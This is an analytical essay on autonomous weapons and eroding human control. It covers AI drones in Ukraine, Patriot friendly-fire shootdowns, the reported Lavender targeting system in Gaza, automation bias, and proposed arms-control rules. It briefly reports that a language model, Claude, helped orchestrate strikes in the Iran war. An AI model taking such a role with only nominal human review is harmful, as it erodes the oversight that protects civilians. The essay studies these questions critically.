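Several headlines called the Zaporizhzhia drone fully autonomous, although a person had chosen the petrol station. Russia could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific group of targets" that people had determined, so the drone would not meet the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon. The deaths also seem to have resulted from bad flying rather than a recognition error, so a drone on its way to fixed coordinates might have hit the same building.

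Ukraine has been moving in the same direction. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

These cases show how quickly jamming creates demand for longer flights without an operator. The V2U lost its modem within a few months. In about two years, the Molniya went from following whatever an operator had marked to apparently choosing a tank at a petrol station. Russia and Ukraine never agreed on a limit to autonomy, so these cases don't show that an agreed limit failed.

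### From radars to people

A drone's target class can widen even if the drone flies no further. Early weapons that searched for targets mostly looked for things that are easy to tell apart from their surroundings, while weapons with cameras can search for almost anything. Target classes have not widened steadily over time, however, since mines were killing people long before any weapon searched for radars.

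| Target class | What the weapon detects | What it might hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | A type of radio signal | A radar on its own side |
| Incoming missiles | Speed and course | A friendly aircraft |
| Ships | Size, shape or noise | A merchant ship |
| Armoured vehicles | Shape and heat | A tractor or a friendly tank |
| Fuel tanks and similar sites | Shape | A site with no military use |
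| People | Shape and movement | A civilian, a medic or a soldier surrendering |

Recognition gets harder further down the table, and the legal question also changes. A correctly identified enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target. A propane tank is a lawful target only if it contributes to the war, and a camera can't determine that from its shape. With people, even perfect recognition of a uniform is not enough, because soldiers are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard thinks the technology alone is unlikely to distinguish civilians from soldiers on a complex battlefield.

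Software makes it easy to widen the class of targets. The standard public version of YOLOv5 is already trained to recognise 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and trucks. Bondar reports that the V2U can visually recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. An army that uses a network like YOLOv5 to target trucks may be able to add people by changing a setting, although making the result reliable would take much more work.

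The move from targeting objects to targeting people is nevertheless a change in kind. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) criticizes governments for not addressing weapons that target people, and calls for a ban on them. An army could obey such a ban and still kill many people inside the vehicles its drones select. But the line between a weapon that targets trucks and one that targets people is at least fairly clear.

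There is little evidence that machines have already selected people to attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) gives a more direct account. In it, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test two years earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says the test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut. According to Futurism, each drone was designed to fly to the front and loiter for roughly ten minutes before a "terminator mode" began. The software would then attack any target it found in a set area. "Everything it sees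 will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said. Nobody had a video feed or any other link to the drones.

Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and, by Kokhanovskyy's account, found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Futurism called this the first confirmed death from a fully autonomous weapon, but "confirmed" is too strong. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed and places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town under heavy fighting where soldiers could have died in many other ways. UNITED24 Media described Kokhanovskyy's statements in August 2026 as the only evidence that such an attack had killed soldiers. He had no obvious reason to invent a story that might embarrass his own side, but he makes drones for a living and may have a commercial interest in the claim.

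If the account of this test is true, Ukraine tried the widest possible target class in mid-2024, before automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight was common. It then spent two years mainly buying drones that attack what a pilot has marked. An army can evidently try an extreme use of autonomy without making it normal, which does not fit a simple story of human control gradually slipping.

### Why commanders still want a person involved

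Official rules account for part of Ukraine's restraint. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the rules cover. The tests in Crimea suggest they at least allow experiments.

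Many soldiers also describe their work as human-controlled. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) cites a Ukrainian commander who said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. In October 2026, soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026) that drones can find, follow and destroy a target, but that people still decide whether to attack.

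It is unclear how much a person decides in such an attack. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a soldier who said that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who presses "attack" at that point has selected a particular object, so he has followed a rule that a human must pick each target, but he is relying on the software to identify it.

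Commanders also have military reasons for keeping people involved, most obviously to avoid friendly fire. Near a front, an army's own vehicles constantly bring supplies and evacuate the wounded. If 0.5 of them enter each square kilometre per hour, a weapon searching 10 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter 2.5 of them on average. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so the software may not be able to distinguish the two sides' vehicles by shape alone. A commander would have to keep his own troops out of the area for the whole search, which takes careful planning and prevents them from using that ground.

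Recognition is also unreliable. A drone that attacks by itself may waste its warhead on a burnt-out wreck that an experienced pilot would ignore. InternetUA points out that even Kokhanovskyy's test did not establish how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

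Militaries can also counter jamming without autonomy. Russia was the first to deploy fibre-optic drones at scale, according to The Strategist. These trail a long cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. After losing access to the satellite service Starlink in early 2026, Russia also used mesh networks more, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Both methods can keep a pilot in control until the strike, but their main drawback is limited range. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits endurance, and a mesh network needs enough drones in the right places.

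These are good reasons for restraint, but most of them would weaken over a long war. Better software would reduce friendly fire and wasted drones. A shortage of pilots would make drones that don't need them more attractive, and fibre-optic cables are little help against a target 80 kilometres away. Ukraine's commanders have so far had practical reasons to do roughly what their ministry's rules require. A limit on autonomy would be harder to maintain once a drone that searched alone for hours worked better than one with a pilot.

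## Looser human supervision

An army can require a person to approve every strike and still lose most of the control the approval is meant to provide. The reviewer needs time to consider the target, information about it from a source other than the machine, an understanding of how the machine fails, and the power to refuse. All of these tend to shrink as the number of targets grows, even if the rules stay the same.

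### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each target gets through 6 an hour. One who spends 20 seconds gets through 180. If R reviewers share N targets an hour, they can spend an average of 60R/N minutes on each. For ten reviewers, this gives:

| Targets per hour | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 60 | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 3 minutes |
| 600 | 1 minute |
| 1,800 | 20 seconds |

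If the software produces targets faster than this army trains reviewers, the time spent reviewing each target can fall to 20 seconds without anyone deciding that 20 seconds is enough.

A reviewer with less time can check less about each target. In ten minutes he can watch recent video of a house and look into who lives there, but in 20 seconds he can only read a summary, which may come from the same software that suggested the target. He has no time to find out why the software picked this person, so he learns little about its mistakes. He may still be able to reject a target, but if he has to spend ten minutes explaining each rejection, he could approve 30 targets in the same time, and his commander will notice the difference.

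Mistakes can therefore grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose that 10% of the software's suggestions are wrong. The slow reviewer sees 0.6 wrong ones an hour, and if he catches 80% of them, he approves a wrong target about once every eight hours. The fast reviewer sees 18 an hour, and if he catches only 10%, he approves about 16 wrong targets every hour. That is 135 times as many mistakes as the slow reviewer makes, from 30 times as many targets. These catch rates are invented, but mistakes also outpace targets, to a lesser extent, whenever hurrying makes a reviewer less likely to notice an error.

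### The Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews have worked under this kind of pressure for decades. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but later came to rely on it.

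In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to control each step. The army was very pleased with Patriot's performance and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Some of this confidence rested on doubtful figures. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but that a congressional report put the share below 9%.

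On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had seen a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows how poorly equipped the crew were to supervise the system. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, and the jet's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew could have held fire, and the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as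 its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew had therefore supervised the shot properly by the army's own standard.

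Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and one did. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 and killed its pilot. The standby order gave a person the final say, but this helped only if he remembered what his order would make the system do.

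The statistics help to explain why crews trusted Patriot so much. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot shot down two of them, a low error rate of about one flight in 20,000. However, it fired on only 11 occasions, 9 of them against real missiles, so 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. The 18% is the more relevant figure because a crew has to decide only when the screen shows a threat, but crews learn very little about that rate from months of uneventful operation.

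The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas; eight of the engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did. A rule that slowed every shot might have saved three aircrew but also let a missile through to a crowded base. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

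Supervision did become stricter after the F-18's loss. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, but similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. So an army can tighten human control during a war, but here the dead were the coalition's own aircrew, and their commanders had strong reason to demand a change. Civilians on the other side have much less influence over an army that misidentifies them.

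### How practice sets the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons and norms, argues that such practice shapes expectations as well as causing accidents. She and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, examined the failures of four in detail, and concluded that decades of use have established what counts as an acceptable role for a human. Militaries added automatic functions one software update at a time, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Because each update seemed reasonable, governments never openly debated whether the operator's remaining role was enough.

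Some of the best support for this argument comes from an American law that since 1987 has barred missile defence systems from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". According to Bode and Watts, nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision. Hawley writes that the requirement for human control had little effect on how the army built or used these systems, and that people thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to satisfy it. The law sets a graded standard, much like the one in the later directive on autonomous weapons, and it seems to have required almost nothing in practice.

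A human can also lack control when the weapon is not in automatic mode. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Commanders had warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. The crew could not reach their superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. If so, a human made the decision with poor information, and more automation might have helped.

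Bode and Watts chose these cases because supervision failed in them, so they cannot show how often it works. The tighter rules after 2003 also suggest that militaries sometimes reject practices they have drifted into. But Bode's main claim does not depend on accidents being common. When Singapore told the Geneva talks that constant human control was impossible in air defence, it used existing practice to argue about what a new rule could demand. In this way, a standard suited to missiles that arrive in seconds could spread to attacks on houses, where there is usually more time.

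### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* described a system that Israel used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation, published with the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, based on data such as phone use and social connections, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

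By their account, Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. One officer said he "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

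An army would be tempted to shorten reviews because of the time it would save. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need 77 days to review 37,000 people at ten minutes each, but less than three days at 20 seconds each.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which can include people who are not fighters, and a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. The army also kept changing the score at which a person became a target, and an accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. Officers said that on days when the list ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, and the system then produced police officers and civil defence staff. The size of the sample is not the problem, because if it contained 300 people, the sampling error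 would be only about three or four percentage points.

Even at 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 identifications would be wrong. According to one officer, a common mistake was to identify a militant's son or brother because the militant had given him his phone. Checking for a man's voice was quick, but it would catch hardly any of the mistakes because the software seldom picked a woman.

The officers also describe supervision loosening during a single war. They checked the machine's work at first, but came to rely on it, and superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. An officer could presumably still reject a target, but he would have needed a reason, and the checks gave him little chance to find one.

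### What Israel denies

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike.

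Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks the two accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. He notes that the military's statement does not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. The accounts still conflict on whether the software makes predictions. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and setting a threshold. The footage supports the officers' account of what the technology can do, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

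The pace of the bombing, from which Elliott also infers haste, is much weaker evidence of 20-second reviews than the officers' testimony. Israel announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Ten lawyers doing nothing else would have had almost 17 minutes per target. Israel had probably examined some of the targets before the war, and the 100 hours ended well before the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender. A former American military lawyer replied to Elliott that a lawyer need not review every target, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution.

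*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully verify claims about Israel's systems without access to them, but judges that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It is reasonable to believe that some officers approved low-ranking targets in about 20 seconds, but less certain that this was normal across the army or throughout the war.

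The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, concludes that either Israel's procedure could not cope with the number of targets, or it was adequate but Israel cannot document it well enough for independent review. Either would be a problem for an army that wants other countries to believe in its human control.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

Much less is known about the American war with Iran in 2026. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes the American use of Anthropic's model Claude there as an example of AI that gathers and analyses data so that planners can decide faster. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the attacks, which NOTUS put at 1,000 in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, slightly above Israel's rate in its first 100 hours in Gaza.

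At 42 targets an hour, seven reviewers working at once could spend ten minutes on each target, so the rate does not show that people merely approved what the model suggested. It also does not show how many of the targets came from Claude, since planners may have chosen many of them before the war and used the model to rank them. To judge the supervision, an investigator would need to know how many people checked the targets, what they looked at and how often they rejected one.

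### Recommending a target and choosing one

Lavender and Claude only recommend targets, so they are not autonomous weapons. Even a treaty banning all autonomous weapons would not cover them, and the Geneva description does not either.

This is a serious gap in the rule that a human must pick each target. The officer who listened for a man's voice approved a particular person before the attack, so he arguably complied. A soldier who sends a drone to search an empty desert for tanks has broken the rule, although he may have thought much harder about what it could hit. An army under a strict ban on autonomous weapons would have good reason to let software recommend the targets and keep a person only to approve them.

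Extending the rule to all software that helps with targeting would make it too broad. Armies use databases, maps and image analysis to find targets, and some of these tools help them avoid civilians. A more practical rule would define what the person must do before an approval counts as his own decision.

### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is good reason to doubt it. Time pressure makes it worse, but it can also affect people who are not in a hurry. When a machine is usually right, its users come to see checking it as a waste of effort.

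Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the American directive, and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects people's trust in it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to defer to it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more trusting without improving his judgement. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than training them, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who were not under attack.

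The army's experience with Patriot suggests that training helps up to a point. After 2003, instructors added incidents like the two shootdowns to the training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been accepting that the system can be wrong. But the army did not lengthen the training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In later tests of new software, crews went on making similar mistakes when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert through hours of watching a machine that almost never fails, so he thinks it may be unreasonable to ask for reliable supervision.

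There is a reasonable case for deferring to the software. One of the officers who used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If software is right 90% of the time and a hurried, grieving officer is right 70% of the time, an officer who overrules it whenever he disagrees will usually make the result worse. His review helps only if he has information that the software lacks, such as that the phone has changed hands. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can add almost nothing, however conscientious he is.

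### When a human's presence counts

Bode and Watts propose that operators must understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice and abort the attack. These conditions are sensible, but each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so an army could weaken them just as it could weaken "appropriate" judgment. A rule would need to tie them to something an inspector can count or look up.

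Time is the easiest to specify. A rule could cap the number of targets one person may approve in an hour, and a log would show whether an army had complied. For attacks on buildings and people, a cap of six an hour would rule out the practice the Israeli officers described. Air defence would need an exception, preferably one that limits what the weapon may fire at.

A rule could require that the human supervisor have at least one source of information that did not pass through the software making the recommendation. The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and that a second person approve the riskier strikes. A file could record both checks. A Patriot in automatic mode goes ahead with an attack if nobody responds in time, but a rule could require the weapon to cancel the attack instead.

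Understanding and the power to refuse are harder to write down, but an army can test for them by slipping known mistakes into a reviewer's queue, with safeguards so nobody acts on them. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵), while one who approves everything would always miss all five. A rejection rate alone would show much less, because a reviewer can reject targets at random to look careful.

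Much of this depends on decisions made before the war. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army has fielded a system, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. If the screen does not show why the software chose a target, the reviewer cannot find out, however low the cap on approvals is. But certification, like the American senior review, cannot guarantee that there will be enough reviewers later. An army short of reviewers could keep within a cap of six approvals an hour by using barely trained people. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado.

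## Proposals for a sharper limit

Rules about how a person approves a target are hard to check from outside and don't cover weapons that need no approval. Governments could instead ban particular uses of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross still appeals for "meaningful human control" in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), but the rules it proposes are much more specific.

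In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied why some attempts to limit weapons, from antiquity to the present, worked. They concluded that governments want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value, and that military value matters most. To work, the limit must also be clear, armies must be able to keep it in practice, and each side needs some way to observe what the other does. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

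These criteria suggest three tests for any proposed rule. The answers here are rough judgments:

| Proposed rule | Is a breach a yes-or-no matter? | Can an enemy see it? | What does keeping it cost in war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapon may target people | Yes, with a few borderline cases | Sometimes, from a captured weapon | Moderate, and more under heavy jamming |
| Autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature | Yes for tanks and warships, less so for trucks | Sometimes, from what they hit | Moderate, but high against an enemy who uses civilian vehicles |
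| A person must approve every strike | Yes, if the rule defines approval | Rarely | High under jamming, and prohibitive against missiles |
| No search may exceed a fixed time, area or number of strikes | Yes | Partly, by watching flights | Depends on the numbers |
| No weapon may have unpredictable effects | No | Almost never | Low at first |
| A human must decide on any nuclear launch | Yes for the order itself | No | Very low |

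### Weapons that target people

In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed a ban on developing or using any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way, which would probably include a drone that homes in on soldiers' phones. The quoted words echo the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1*, some participants had asked for such an explicit ban before the March session, but the July draft of the Geneva report did not contain one.

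The main reason for the ban is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. He may look to a sensor much like a soldier about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Even governments disagree about the white flag, which some treat as surrender and others only as a request to talk. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and terrorists could obtain such weapons once armies had them.

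A breach would rarely be a matter of degree, because a weapon's software either targets people or it doesn't. One borderline case is a drone that targets every moving motorcycle. A motorcycle is an object, but the drone is in practice targeting the riders.

An enemy might discover a breach by examining a captured drone, but would have to work out what the drone does after it recognises someone. The ability to recognise people would not be enough to prove a breach, since a careful army might want its drones to call off an attack when a civilian walks into view.

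The ban would restrict armies less than it first seems to. Pilots could still attack soldiers, and a drone could still follow a soldier whom a pilot had marked, because the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a chosen target. Armies would give up only drones that hunt for people by themselves, and there is little evidence that any army relies on these yet. But such drones could become very useful if soldiers move on foot in small groups and jamming cuts the link before a pilot can find them.

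### Crewed vehicles and other objects

The proposed ban would still let an autonomous weapon attack a tank, which usually has a crew of three or four, or a troop carrier, which can hold ten or more people. This seems inconsistent if the objection to these weapons is that machines should not decide who dies. After the 2016 Geneva talks, the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* the principle that "only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans". A drone that selects an occupied tank violates this principle as plainly as one that selects a soldier on foot.

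The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect civilians and soldiers who have stopped fighting. An enemy tank will probably still be a lawful target when the drone arrives. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, considered attacks on crewed vehicles less worrying for this reason. He added that even a very large attack of this kind would mostly harm the enemy's armed forces. Similarly, the 1997 treaty bans mines that people set off but allows mines meant for vehicles.

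Some people in military vehicles would still be at risk of unlawful attack. A crew may be climbing out to surrender when the drone arrives. Some armies also build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers, and a drone that recognises the hull could easily miss the red cross painted on it, particularly at night.

The ICRC's other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The law of war also lets armies attack many other objects because of how the enemy uses them, where they are or what the enemy plans to do with them. Unlike a warship, such an object may have a military role only for a time. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

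If the reports about the drone are right, this rule would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. The rule is less clear for a plain army truck or a pickup with a machine gun on the back. Governments could reduce the doubt by agreeing on a list of vehicle types, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

The enemy can see which objects an army's drones destroy, so this rule is a little easier to monitor than most. If dozens of drones with no radio link hit moving civilian cars, the enemy has good reason to suspect a violation. But a single burnt-out car is weak evidence, since a human pilot may have chosen it.

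If autonomous drones may attack armoured vehicles but not pickups, armies also have an incentive to protect their soldiers by moving them in pickups. This would disadvantage an enemy that followed the rule, and it would put civilians who drive similar trucks in more danger from every other weapon. A ban on attacking perfectly recognisable targets would create the same incentive, so governments cannot avoid it just by writing the list more carefully.

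### Approval of every strike

Wallach wanted designated military personnel to approve, in real time, each attack on a soldier or on a target that might contain both soldiers and civilians. Ordering the attack in advance would not count as approval, and neither would watching the weapon, ready to stop it. If the rule also specifies what the person must check before approving, there is a clear yes or no answer to whether it was broken. The enemy will rarely see a breach, for the same reasons that it can rarely tell who chose a drone's target.

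Wallach imagined a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a fixed map position. While the robot is on its way, the military outpost at that position becomes a makeshift hospital. A strict rule would require a person to look at the site again before the robot explodes. But the same rule would forbid many cruise missiles, which no one can redirect after launch, and governments would not give those up. Wallach expected them to insist on a definition that separates new autonomous weapons from the missiles they already own.

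Defence against missiles needs an exception, as Wallach accepted. The simplest one would allow automatic fire at objects with nobody aboard. It would probably cover more attacks as armies replace crewed aircraft and vehicles with uncrewed ones, but if that is the only reason it grows, the growth is fairly harmless. The danger is misidentification. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado thought they were firing at a missile, so they would have been within the exception.

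Jamming is a harder problem because it affects ordinary attacks. A rule that a person must pick each target still allows the weapon to guide itself over the last stretch of its flight, but this does not help when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target.

A rule that a person must pick each target makes an army give up more hits as the enemy's jamming improves. In an invented example, an army launches 1,000 drones, and 600 keep their link long enough for a pilot to mark a target. Three-quarters of those hit, for 450 hits. The other 400 could search by themselves, and 30% of them would hit something useful, adding 120. The rule therefore makes the army give up 120 of 570 possible hits, or 21%. If better jamming leaves only 200 drones with a link, the army can get 150 hits under the rule and 390 without it, so it gives up 62%.

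An enemy can therefore make this rule much harder to keep by buying more jammers, without breaking any promise. In a note to the 2020 post, Aguirre argued that small human-piloted drones could provide most of the advantages of autonomous ones, except in rare circumstances when someone blocks the signal, but such jamming has become routine in Ukraine.

### Fixed limits on time, area and number of strikes

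The ICRC also wants limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many targets it may engage, but it does not propose figures. It would restrict these weapons to places without civilians and require them to destroy or disable themselves if nobody can supervise them.

Governments have put numbers into weapons treaties before. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, exempts certain weapons that contain fewer than ten bombs. Each bomb must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. In 1907, governments agreed that a drifting contact mine, a very simple autonomous weapon, must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it. But this limit didn't cover mines that stayed anchored, and navies laid hundreds of thousands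 of anchored mines in the two world wars.

A limit of ten minutes or five square kilometres would be clear once both sides had accepted it. Since no single figure suits every place, governments could set one limit for populated areas and a looser one elsewhere, using maps agreed on in peacetime. Two limits would still be easy to remember, but the maps would be out of date during a war, because people would have fled some towns and crowded into places marked as empty.

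A limit on the number of strikes needs careful wording. Most attack drones explode on their first target, so a limit of five strikes per weapon would not restrain them. An army could send 200 drones to search a city without breaking it. The rule would have to count strikes per human authorisation, but a commander might then authorise 40 groups of five with one tap on a screen.

An enemy who sees a drone circling cannot tell whether it is searching for a target by itself or waiting for its pilot's command. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting physical features instead, since these are easier to observe and harder to change than software. To prevent swarms that attack people, for example, governments could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. Such a ban may have been conceivable in 2022, but armies now use these drones in huge numbers every month and would hardly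 agree to it. Limits on payload would restrict armies less, although they too would weaken weapons that humans fully control.

### Weapons with unpredictable effects

Another ICRC proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The idea has more support than the other bans the ICRC has proposed. The July 2026 draft of the Geneva report already prohibited using these weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Governments could accept that prohibition fairly easily because it mostly repeats existing law.

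It is also the least sharp of the six rules. As Wallach points out, predictability comes in degrees, and weapons makers can only estimate it. For example, to be 95% confident that its drone misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, an army would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. It would have to start again after a significant change to the software, and the tests would not cover disguises the enemy invents later.

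A narrower version would forbid weapons that change their own targeting software after launch. Wallach considered it foolhardy to deploy such systems, and the ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning are especially likely to be unlawful. This rule would be nearly unambiguous, but it would forbid very little, because an army can train a neural network before launch, stop it from learning further and load it into a drone.

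Commanders have their own reasons to want predictable weapons, so the rule would burden them little at first. But Aguirre expects this to change when autonomous weapons fight each other. If a drone always dodges left, its owner can easily understand it, but the enemy can also easily shoot it down. Armies would then have a reason to make their weapons less predictable, and outsiders could not readily tell whether they had.

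### Human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement was short and not legally binding, and it included no inspections. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of it.

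The commitment is easy to state, and a country gives up little by keeping it. An automatic launch would save a few minutes and could guarantee retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared such an attack, but it reportedly still left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Missiles on hidden submarines provide much of the same assurance of retaliation without automation.

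Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. But each side has strong reason to keep the restrictions even if the other secretly breaks them, because an error in its own system could lead to its destruction. Undetected violations are therefore a less serious weakness than they would be if either side had much to gain by cheating. The restrictions also depend less on fear of retaliation, which Scharre and Lamberth consider essential to most wartime restraint.

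The agreement doesn't cover what happens before the decision. Software might interpret the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is real and recommend a response, while a president has perhaps ten minutes to think. A human would still decide, but he might have no more independent information than the Israeli officers who approved targets from a list. Requiring separate human analysts to confirm the warning would address this, but it would use some of the ten minutes.

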